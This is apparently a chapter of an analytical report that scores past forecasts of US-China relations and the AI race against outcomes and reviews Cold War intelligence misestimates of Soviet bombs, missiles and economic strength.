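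In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe the method, which they began with three scenarios for 2025. The AI industry booms in two of them, one with rising US-China tension and one with falling tension. In the third, tension rises, the economy weakens, and AI companies come to depend on defense money. They dropped a fourth, falling tension with a declining industry, because experts thought it unlikely. They then broke each scenario into near-term trends, and each trend into quantities that someone already measures. For rising tension they chose trade between the two countries, the share of US extraordinary-ability visas that go to Chinese citizens, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China, and the number of Chinese flights that make Japan scramble its fighters.

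About 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students, predicted these figures. Page and colleagues compared each forecast with a projection that simply continued the historical trend:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent range

The projection for trade in 2021 was $647 billion, but the crowd expected $505 billion. Dividing the difference by the width of the range, $156 billion, gives a departure of −0.9, a large drop and therefore a sign of tension. The average departure across the four measures was 0.6 in the direction of more tension. It would have been 0.8 if trade had been given half the weight and the Japanese flights very little.

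In October 2020, the crowd's forecasts favored the two scenarios with rising tension. Tension did rise, and by 2025 the world most resembled the scenario that combined it with an AI boom. That scenario was wrong on one point. It included deep divisions between the Pentagon and AI companies, but in 2025 four leading companies signed contracts with the Pentagon.

Page and colleagues used US-China goods trade as their main illustration. That trade exceeded $650 billion in 2021, according to the Census Bureau, so the crowd's forecast was about $150 billion too low, while the trend line was almost exactly right. Trade then reached a record in 2022, the year Washington imposed its chip controls, so anyone using trade to measure tension would have concluded that relations were improving.

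#### How accurate was the crowd?

In March 2021, CSET scored the first 16 questions that asked for a figure of this kind. The crowd's average error was 0.28 on the trend-departure scale, compared with 0.54 for the trend projection. The crowd did clearly better than the projection on nine questions and clearly worse on two. It got the direction right on all three measures of US-China relations, but not the size.

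| Measure | Departure the crowd expected | Actual departure |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable American views of China | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| US-China trade, 2020 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Extraordinary-ability visas to Chinese citizens | −0.7 | −1.5 |

The result is weaker than the averages suggest. More than a third of the crowd's total advantage came from one question, on how many software jobs would allow remote work. Forecasters knew the pandemic had changed the answer, but a trend line drawn from older data could not reflect that change. CSET also warned that some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer.

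Later accuracy figures are less useful because the program's rankings use relative Brier scores, which compare each forecaster with the rest of the crowd. In January 2022 Foretell became INFER, which a University of Maryland laboratory ran with the software company Cultivate Labs. In 2024 it moved to RAND and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. By the end, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts, and the program had scored 298 questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that a team of 50 selected forecasters beat the crowd throughout the year, but forecasters can beat a crowd that is itself inaccurate. A separate score for the China questions, compared with the score of a no-change forecast, would be much more informative.

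#### American opinion of China in 2022

A few days before the 2020 presidential election, CSET published a crowd forecast that 68 percent of Americans would view China unfavorably in 2022 if Joe Biden won, and 74 percent if Donald Trump won. The figure at the time was 73 percent.

Biden won, and the figure for 2022 was 82 percent, according to the Pew Research Center report *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). On its face, the crowd's forecast was 14 points off and wrong about the direction.

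But Pew had changed its method. The 73 percent came from telephone interviews and the 82 percent from an online panel, whose members are more willing to criticize China. In March 2020 Pew used both methods, and the unfavorable share was 66 percent by telephone and 79 percent online. If that 13-point difference still held in 2022, a telephone poll would have found about 69 percent, and the crowd's forecast would have been off by one point. The difference may have changed in two years, so the forecast could have been anywhere from excellent to bad. Forecasting questions that name a source should also specify the method the source will use.

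The other half of the forecast can't be scored because Trump lost in 2020, but his second term offers a hint. The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China fell from 81 percent in 2024, Biden's last year, to 71 percent in March 2026, and the share who call China an enemy fell from 42 to 28 percent. Forecasters in 2020 had assumed that Trump would mean more hostility, but by 2026 he was seeking a deal with Xi, and most of the recent softening in opinion was among Democrats.

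### Yan Xuetong's 298 predictions

In 2013 Yan Xuetong, who directs the Institute of International Relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published *Inertia of History*, a book about what China and the world would look like in 2023. Ten years later he checked his own predictions, and The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong* gives his results in translation. He found 298 predictions, two of which he could not judge for lack of data. He counted one prediction as half right because he had expected China and the United States to have the most internet users, but India had passed the United States. In total, he scored 243.5 of the 296 predictions he could judge as correct, or 82.3 percent.

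Yan regards anything above 65 percent as proof that a method is scientifically sound, and he compares his result with weather forecasts, which he says are about 90 percent accurate two days ahead. He does not compare the 65 percent with what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. Without that comparison, the same overall hit rate could reflect very different levels of skill. If 200 of the 296 predictions were things most informed people expected in 2013, such as China growing faster than Germany, and 95 percent of them came true, then Yan was right on 53.5 of the other 96, or 56 percent, which is little better than tossing a coin. If only 50 were that predictable, he was right on about 80 percent of the rest, and the book is impressive.

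The book also gave no probabilities, so readers can't check Yan's calibration or tell whether he was more confident in the predictions that came true than in those that failed. He also scored his own predictions, as did the consultancy SinoInsider, whose *China 2022 Outlook Review* (2023) reports that 38 of the firm's 41 predictions for 2022 came true. Yan accepts part of this criticism, writing that a prediction in line with mainstream opinion has little value even if it is correct.

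His list of errors is more useful than his score. He overestimated China's growth in many fields, which he blames on national pride. He also expected China's neighbors to seek better relations with it as it grew stronger. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines did the opposite, and several countries that had relied on China for growth and on the United States for security moved closer to the United States on both. These shifts are some of the best evidence for race claim 4, the forecast that countries will sort into two camps, although their main causes were Chinese power and territorial disputes, not AI.

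Yan also found that he had paid too little attention to individual leaders, who can reverse a trend to stay in power. His examples include Russia's annexation of Crimea and Trump's trade war. Most of his mistakes concerned the second half of the decade, especially 2022 and 2023. He now recommends forecasting the first five years from existing trends and looking for possible breaks in those trends in the next five. This fits Tetlock's finding that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look.

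### War over Taiwan by 2025 or 2027

China claims self-governing Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to the island could become real "in the next six years." That made 2027 the most quoted date in the debate. In January 2023 an Air Force general, Mike Minihan, gave his officers an earlier date, writing, "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025."

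No war came in 2025. Minihan's Brier score is 0.36 if his gut feeling meant a 60 percent chance of war, and 0.81 if it meant 90 percent. He wrote the memo to speed up his units' training, and a commander has reasons to plan for a war he thinks unlikely, but newspapers reported the memo as a prediction.

People use 2027 both as the date by which China's military should be ready to invade Taiwan and as the date when China will invade. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi Jinping had told his military to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to do it. He may never make that decision. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

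Other forecasters had also become less worried. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* collects several of their judgments. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, still considered an invasion unlikely in May 2026, mainly because the United States might intervene. Amanda Hsiao, a China analyst, argued in March that Xi's purge of his top commanders had put off an invasion for at least two years. Hsiao's forecast is more useful to check later because it gives both a reason and a time period.

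Crowd forecasters consistently gave low odds to conflict over Taiwan. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that its crowd gave a 1 percent chance to a Chinese invasion, blockade or attack on Taiwan's main island between October 2024 and April 2025, and the same for the six months from November 2025. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd's final estimate of the chance of a deadly clash between Chinese and Taiwanese forces before October 2025 was also 1 percent. All of these forecasts score almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of zero on every question would score at least as well.

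The final estimate is also the easiest to get right, because little time is left for anything to happen. When the site asked the same question about the period up to October 2026, the crowd still put the chance at 16 percent in January.

A 1 percent chance of war over Taiwan every six months, if it stayed constant, would add up to 18 percent over ten years. So someone can agree with the crowd's forecast for the next six months and still think such a war is one of the larger risks of the coming decade. The absence of war since 2021 is evidence mainly against forecasts that named a particular year.

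### When would China's economy pass America's?

Whether forecasts that China's economy would overtake that of the United States have come true depends on the measure. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in China, its economy became larger than the US economy in 2014, according to the International Monetary Fund. Members of a modeling team wrote in The Hill that a 1999 version of their International Futures model had forecast the crossover for exactly that year. That is remarkably accurate for a forecast made 15 years ahead. But the team chose this example to show that long-range forecasting works, and one selected success can't show how often the model was wrong.

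At market exchange rates, the measure most people have in mind, China's economy has still not overtaken that of the United States. Goldman Sachs economists suggested in 2003 that this would happen around 2040. By the end of that decade they had brought the date forward to 2027, and in 2010 *The Economist* guessed 2019. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, forecast 2028 in December 2020 and 2036 two years later. By then Goldman Sachs had also pushed its date back, to about 2035.

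The dates jump around because of simple arithmetic. If China's economy is a fraction *r* of America's, and grows faster by *g* a year when both are measured in dollars, it catches up after about

*T* = ln(1/*r*) ÷ *g* years

In 2021 China's economy was about three quarters the size of America's. It would have caught up in 7 years, by 2028, if it had grown 4 percentage points a year faster than America's, but in 19 years if it had grown 1.5 points faster. Nobody can forecast the difference in growth that precisely, because it depends on inflation and the exchange rate as well as real growth. After 2021 a property crash, falling prices and a weaker currency in China, together with high inflation in the United States, made China's economy grow more slowly than America's in dollar terms. By 2024 it had fallen to under two thirds the size of America's. From there, catching up with a 1.5-point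 advantage would take about 30 years.

Most of these forecasters extrapolated recent growth. They brought the date closer when China was booming and pushed it back when China slowed, so their latest dates may prove as inaccurate as the earlier ones. Yan's error about China's growth was in the same direction as the banks', which suggests that national pride was not the only cause.

Others expected the Communist Party to lose power. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that this would happen within ten years. China's economy instead grew more than fivefold in dollar terms over that decade, and the party is still in power. Experts continued to disagree in 2020, when Page and colleagues cited one who foresaw an ascendant China and another who foresaw the end of Communist rule.

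### Freedom through trade

Many Americans expected trade to make China freer. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, President George H. W. Bush argued that once people have commercial incentives, "the move to democracy becomes inexorable." In 1996, the Stanford economist Henry Rowen predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015, because he expected its income by then to reach a level at which few countries were dictatorships. China did become about as rich as he expected, but it did not become a democracy. It was jailing human rights lawyers in 2015, and it abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018.

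President Clinton's 2000 argument for letting China into the World Trade Organization (WTO) was more careful than people remember. He said that membership would not create a free society overnight but would move China in the right direction faster than rejection would. Steinberg's *What Went Wrong?* quotes the speech and a study by Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, who found that most advocates of engagement hoped for political reform but did not base the policy on it. They thought a stable and prosperous China would be less dangerous than a weak one.

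This is a partial defense, and Steinberg helped make the policy he assesses, as a senior official under Clinton and Obama. In the same speech, Clinton also joked that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall, but the Chinese government went on to control it. Clinton's main forecast can't be scored because it compares what happened in China with what would have happened if the WTO had rejected it, and race claim 6 has the same weakness.

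Some people foresaw the disappointment. Nancy Pelosi, then a member of the House, warned that China had a pattern of breaking trade agreements. The political scientist John Mearsheimer has argued for decades that a rising China and the United States were bound to clash. He was right about the rivalry, though his forecast had no date, and the war he considers a serious risk hasn't happened. In a 1973 long-range paper on China, which ChinaTalk calls "halfway-reliable," CIA analysts expected Maoism to be flexible and thought China's later leaders might be authoritarian but much less ideological. That describes the China of the 1990s better than the expectation of democracy does.

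### Could a different decision have changed the outcome?

If particular mistakes soured US-China relations, a forecaster should watch for similar decisions. Steinberg examines three decisions that critics often call mistakes and considers what would have happened if each had been made differently.

After Tiananmen, Washington could have ended normal trade with China. Steinberg thinks Deng Xiaoping would have accepted isolation to keep control, so the most likely result would have been an earlier confrontation. He grants that American negotiators could have held out for a better deal on China's entry to the WTO, but factory jobs were already disappearing and might have moved to other low-cost countries. His third case is the 2012 standoff at Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. American officials helped arrange for both China and the Philippines to withdraw their ships, but only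 the Philippines did. A tougher American stance might have worked, as it did in 1996 when Clinton sent two aircraft carriers toward Taiwan. But some observers think that humiliation convinced Beijing to build a navy that could resist American carriers.

In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) tried to quantify such arguments. They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many others, and sorted American opinion into four schools by how aggressive and how capable each believes China to be. They then estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures, including Chinese military aggression within ten years, a large Chinese lead in technology, and US-China cooperation.

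Next, they considered four alternative histories, in which Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to arm itself, taken a harder line at Scarborough Shoal, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade deal, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. They estimated how each change would alter each school's view of today's China, and worked out what that implied for the school's forecasts. With four schools, five futures and four changes, this produced 80 new probabilities to compare with the original 20.

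Hypothetical changes to past events shifted the estimates only slightly, and none made a likely future unlikely. The people most worried about China put the chance of military aggression within ten years at 39 percent, and at 32 percent if Taiwan had armed itself better. Assuming that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had not happened lowered the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan by only 3 percentage points.

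An example with invented numbers shows why the effect is so weak. Suppose a hawk is 80 percent sure that China is aggressive. She puts the chance that China attacks someone within ten years at 45 percent if it is aggressive and 15 percent if it isn't, so her overall forecast is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 15, or 39 percent. If past events had gone differently and she were only 57 percent sure that China is aggressive, her forecast would still be 32 percent. In a calculation like this, an event can affect the forecast only by changing intermediate beliefs such as this one, and the forecast changes by less than those beliefs do.

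The study is a pilot, and its main weakness is that Scoblic and colleagues themselves estimated what each school believes and how far each would change its mind. Their own sense of what is plausible may therefore have produced the small shifts. They acknowledge that they may have misread the experts, and that other events, such as the 2018 trade war, might have mattered more. The study is also about what analysts believe, so it can't show what would have happened.

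Even so, it raises a difficult question for claim 6, the forecast that a particular policy will decide the race. Someone who says that chip controls are decisive should be able to say how much the chance of a Chinese lead would change without them. If it would change by only a few percentage points, the controls may still be worth having, but they would not decide the race. Scoblic and colleagues did not ask about chip controls, but they found that the four schools disagreed less about China's technological prospects than about its military ones.

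### Who saw the thaw coming?

In May 2022 *Politico Magazine* forecast relations between the United States and China with a computer model that the CIA had used and praised. According to HotAir's *Forecasting model used by the CIA predicts a surprising turn*, the model predicted that tension would soon ease significantly. It also predicted that Biden would cut tariffs on consumer goods after a push from his treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, that new trade talks would follow, and that China's premier, Li Keqiang, would become a key player.

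Almost none of the forecast came true. Biden kept the tariffs and raised some of them in 2024. In August 2022 Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises and broke off several channels of communication. The United States imposed the chip controls that October, the same month that Li lost his seat on the party's top committee. Yellen did go to Beijing, but not until July 2023. The model was supposed to estimate who had influence and how they would bargain, but it seems to have represented the whole relationship as bargaining over tariffs.

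Ordinary pessimistic forecasts did better that year. In January 2022, MERICS, a Berlin research institute that specializes in China, gathered the main published forecasts for the year. They predicted that Beijing would keep its zero-Covid policy for the time being, leave its borders closed and turn further inward, which it did until December.

Lee and Thornton (2023), in *Avoiding Fatalism in U.S.-China Relations*, reported a growing sense in both countries that relations could only get worse, and argued against it. In October 2024 Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s*, wrote that calmer relations had become "difficult to imagine," though they tried to describe them. For several months, the pessimism seemed justified. In the spring of 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 percent, and China restricted its exports of rare earths, metals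 that American factories need. In October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed to a truce.

After the truce began, several analysts forecast correctly that it would last. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* forecast that a fragile truce would hold into 2026 because Trump would fear inflation before the November elections. It also expected two meetings between the leaders and perhaps some modest economic agreements. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst, discussed the calm in ChinaTalk's *Party Time! Jon Czin on US-China 2025 and 2026* and described Trump as his own China desk officer. If so, forecasting American policy on China meant forecasting one man's decisions, as it had in 1970. A Brookings paper described a soft landing, a hard split and a period of buying time as possible paths for the rest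 of Trump's term. These scenarios overlap, so almost any outcome would fit at least one of them.

All of these forecasts were about trade and general tension, not agreement on AI. INFER came closer in 2022, when it asked whether the two governments would announce a regular dialogue covering emerging technologies, a step the NSCAI had recommended, between the end of January and the end of June. The crowd's final estimate was 1 percent (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment*, 2022), and the governments announced no such dialogue in that period. But in November 2023 Biden and Xi announced a channel for talks on AI, which would probably have counted. At a steady 1 percent every six months, the chance of an announcement by then would have been only about 4 percent.

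### Claim 3 after Washington and Shenzhen

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Wu described the steps as useful but saw no major breakthrough, and the trade truce was extended by only two months. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, called them only a dialogue on artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026).

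The leaders disagreed openly about the purpose of the talks. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, Trump again rejected global regulation and Xi again asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A 2021 forecast that Beijing would block agreement on AI while Washington pressed for it would have been wrong about both governments, at least in public. A country that is behind has little to lose by asking for rules, so Xi's position doesn't prove that he would accept inspections.

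Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers far more than the 2024 pledge, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Washington was also tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the time.

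The rivalry in race claim 3 has continued, but the forecast that it rules out agreement on AI was wrong in 2023 and 2024 and twice more in 2026. A hard-liner could reasonably answer that these were all agreements to talk, or promises that nobody can check. The skeptics have so far been right that the two countries would not sign a verifiable limit on advanced AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 11 people put the chance of a treaty at 1 percent in *US-China AI Treaty?*, which resolved as no.

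Earlier US-China dialogues give a rough base rate for how long the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" will last. George W. Bush started an economic dialogue in 2006, and it ended with his presidency. Obama's replacement lasted his two terms. The one Trump set up in 2017 held a single round, and so did the Biden administration's talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned when the Biden channel was new that it might become a ritual airing of grievances. No American president in this century has kept his predecessor's dialogue with Beijing under the same name, so a forecaster should give the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" a low chance of still meeting in 2030, and a much higher chance that some successor will be.

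## What went wrong in past estimates of a rival's weapons and economy?

American intelligence agencies made some of their largest Cold War errors in estimating Soviet weapons. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, then forecast hundreds of missiles that Moscow did not build, and later underestimated how many it would build. They made these errors even though the number of bombers or warheads a rival already has should be easier to estimate than whether Washington and Beijing will keep talking about AI, which depends on decisions their leaders have yet to make.

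Part of the explanation is psychological. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, Heuer (1999) blames mental shortcuts that people use when information is incomplete. One is anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting figure when new evidence arrives. In an experiment he describes, people given a random starting figure of 10 percent estimated on average that 25 percent of United Nations members were African, while people given 65 percent estimated 45 percent. Another is mirror imaging, which means assuming that others think as you do. French officers made this mistake in 2022 when they assumed that Putin saw the costs of invading Ukraine as they did.

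Worst-case reasoning means estimating the most dangerous plausible threat instead of the most likely one. In the collection edited by Haines and Leggett, Raymond Garthoff, a former ambassador (not the Douglas Garthoff who reviewed the CIA's political forecasts), explains that it appealed to intelligence officers because they feared that underestimating a threat could lead to defeat, and thought that overestimating it would only lead to unnecessary insurance.

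Politicization means bending a judgment to suit a policy. Richard Betts, a political scientist who commented on Garthoff's essay, thinks CIA analysts rarely did this on purpose during the Cold War. But he thinks unconscious slanting is harder to avoid, because anyone who has learned something about the world has biases.

### The first Soviet bomb

On August 24, 1949, the CIA again reported that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the analysts repeated the 1953 date in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

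The agency's first guess had been better than its later ones. In October 1946 it expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Its July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (reproduced by Atomic Archive), gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate as the analysts worked on them.

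The analysts had based their estimates on uranium supply. Geological surveys from before the war showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the main sources elsewhere. In the winter of 1946 to 1947, an engineer at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Those shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and nobody knew of another use for so much calcium of that purity.

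Shipping papers, wartime aerial photographs and tests on samples all supported the engineer's report. The analysts still kept their forecast because they believed that Soviet mines could not supply so much uranium. The Soviet Union was already mining deposits in the Urals that they didn't know about. In 1948 they raised their estimate of Soviet reserves but did not change their forecast date for the bomb.

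The analysts also measured Soviet progress against America's own, which misled them less than Steury suggests. He thinks the comparison was misleading because the Soviet program had help from spies, published American accounts and German scientists, and knew from the start that a bomb would work. The United States had taken 31 months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that Soviet scientists had at best a small reactor running, applied the American pace, and got January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later, almost exactly the American pace. The analysts had the wrong starting date, and they treated January 1950 as a remote worst case because of the uranium.

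Confidence in export controls added to the error. Washington had restricted sales of equipment that might help Soviet uranium production, and in a March 1948 report the analysts relied heavily on the assumption that the restrictions were working. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why their estimated date moved later, toward 1953. The case is relevant to race claim 6, the forecast that a particular policy, such as chip export controls, will decide the AI race. A government that restricts a rival's supplies may overrate the effect, especially when it can't see what the rival has found at home. The controls may still have slowed the Soviet program, since it had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

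### What the atomic monopoly brought

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Its monopoly is the closest historical test of race claim 5, the forecast that whoever reaches decisive AI first will gain lasting dominance.

The US atomic monopoly brought much less than dominance. In 1946 Washington proposed international control of atomic energy on terms that let it keep its own bombs until inspections were working, and Moscow refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June, and Mao's armies won the Chinese civil war the next year. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but CIA analysts thought at the time that Moscow was unlikely to want such a war anyway. When the monopoly ended, US officials responded with NSC 68, an April 1950 policy paper that called for massive military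 spending.

The United States kept its lead in nuclear weapons far longer than its monopoly. By Raymond Garthoff's figures, it had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000 in 1980, and 12,700 to 10,700 in 1990. But neither side could attack the other without risking its own destruction, so having more warheads gave the United States little power to dictate to the Soviet Union. A lasting lead in AI could also fail to bring dominance.

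A proponent of claim 5 could reply that the United States never tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into dominance. Some Americans wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but Truman did not. He also had only about 50 bombs in 1948. A less restrained government with a larger stock might have done better, so the case shows only that a monopoly doesn't automatically lead to dominance.

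The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Lasting dominance is more plausible with AI because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might help design its successor, and a country can use advanced AI every day in factories and laboratories without starting a war. But a spy who copies a trained model needs only computers to run it, while one who steals the plans for a bomb still needs uranium and reactors. And in 1949 American aircraft could detect the end of the monopoly by collecting radioactive dust from the test, whereas no comparable signal would show that a second country had reached AGI.

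### The bomber gap and the missile gap

After 1949 the agencies' most famous errors were overestimates. In the mid-1950s they expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of heavy bombers that could reach the United States, and the prospect of a "bomber gap" caused a public outcry. The Air Force supplied the projections, and the other agencies, including the CIA, at first accepted them. The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, then photographed Soviet aircraft factories, and CIA analysts used the pictures to estimate how many bombers the factories could be making. By 1958 the predicted gap had disappeared.

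In the late 1950s, Americans worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and in October they used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. US intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik, they moved that estimate up to 1958 or 1959 and projected a huge force.

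The table compares several projections with what the Soviet Union built, using Garthoff's figures.

| Date of estimate | What the agencies projected | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 to 1957 | 700 to 800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers |
| 1954 to early 1957 | About 700 medium bombers by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
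| February 1960 | 250 medium-range missile launchers by mid-1961, with no later growth | 709 by 1964 |
| December 1960 (Air Force alone) | Up to 1,200 ICBMs by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

US intelligence agencies disagreed sharply about the missile gap. Army and Navy intelligence consistently gave lower and more accurate figures than the CIA, and the Air Force gave much higher ones. When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force thought the missile was finished and already entering service. CIA, Army and Navy analysts correctly thought it had problems. British intelligence, which had much the same raw information as the Americans, also made better ICBM estimates, though it did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

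Several groups benefited from the high estimates. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and the companies that built them stood to profit. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and narrowly won the presidency. Khrushchev gained too, since his propaganda encouraged Americans to believe in a force he didn't have. *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (RealClearHistory, 2021) traces habits that lasted through the rest of the nuclear arms race to this episode.

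But people with a stake in an estimate can still be right. The Army and the Navy competed with the Air Force for money, which gave them a motive to doubt its figures, and they were right to doubt them. In *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal talking paper, the CIA argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it. It blamed the impression that Soviet rockets had made on everyone from analysts to the public. The agency was defending itself, but Sputnik was a real achievement. Analysts could learn far more from it about Soviet rocketry, however, than about how many missiles Moscow would build.

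#### What the satellites showed

American satellites began returning large numbers of photographs of Soviet missile sites in 1961. In September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of existing Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, in the report that the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites had turned out to be empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places that nobody had suspected. The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had built only a few of its first, cumbersome ICBMs while it worked on a better one.

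The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the force at about 50 launchers. The true number was four, so even the corrected estimate was too high. Anchoring on the old estimates is a plausible reason, since both figures lay between them and the truth. Worst-case reasoning is another, since the agencies explained that the top of their range allowed for sites the satellites had not yet covered.

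The table also shows mirror imaging. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and assumed that Soviet planners did too. But the Soviet Union had American and NATO bases close to its borders, and it built large numbers of medium-range bombers and missiles to strike them. The agencies therefore overestimated the long-range force and underestimated the medium-range one during the same years.

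From the early 1960s, US intelligence agencies usually knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but from 1963 to 1968 they underestimated how many it would have several years later. They assumed that Moscow would stop at a few hundred ICBMs, enough to deter an attack, although the United States was building more than 1,000. Even the Air Force, in its 1964 dissent, expected no more than 900 by 1970.

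### Team B

These underestimates gave critics a reason to distrust the agencies. In the mid-1970s several members of the president's intelligence advisory board argued that the CIA was complacent about Soviet weapons and intentions. They wanted more skeptical outsiders to examine the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the head of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives, known as Team B.

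Team B concluded that Moscow was preparing for a third world war as if it were unavoidable and might feel strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly. Someone leaked the general argument to the press.

Most of Team B's specific claims turned out to be wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles and expected a mobile missile defense that never appeared. It described relentless growth in the Soviet military effort just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending. Ten years later, Gorbachev was looking for ways to end the arms race.

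The panel's reasoning was sometimes worse than its numbers. It had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to find submarines without using sound, and it treated the lack of evidence as a cause for worry. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the habits behind this kind of reasoning in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, published the same year. He argued that people fit new information to what they already believe and see a rival's behavior as more planned and coordinated than it is.

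Garthoff calls the exercise ill conceived, and he opposed the panel's politics as well as its figures. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, defended it at the 2001 conference on the CIA's record. He granted that some of its projections were wrong but thought it had made analysts face the possibility that Soviet leaders did not think about nuclear weapons as Americans did. His point about mirror imaging is fair, because American analysts had assumed in the 1960s that a few hundred missiles would satisfy Moscow. Betts regretted that the exercise ended before the two sides had fully confronted each other's arguments. A better exercise would have made both teams give probabilities and dates.

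From 1974 to 1986 the agencies' regular estimates also overstated, every year, how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its long-range nuclear forces. By 1982 CIA analysts had found out why. Each new weapon in the forecast was plausible on its own, but building all of them would have required an enormous rise in spending. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote to warn readers of this problem, but the estimate went out without it. The race narrative has the same problem, since six claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true.

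### How big was the Soviet economy?

Khrushchev boasted in 1961 that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and many officials in Washington had feared this for years. The CIA built its own accounts of the Soviet economy because official Soviet figures were sparse and flattering. James Noren, a retired CIA economist, reviews the results in the collection edited by Haines and Leggett. The agency found that Soviet industrial growth had slowed from 8.6 percent a year in the late 1950s to 6.7 percent in the early 1960s, and that the whole economy had grown only 2.5 percent in 1963. President Johnson sent officials to explain the findings to governments in Western Europe.

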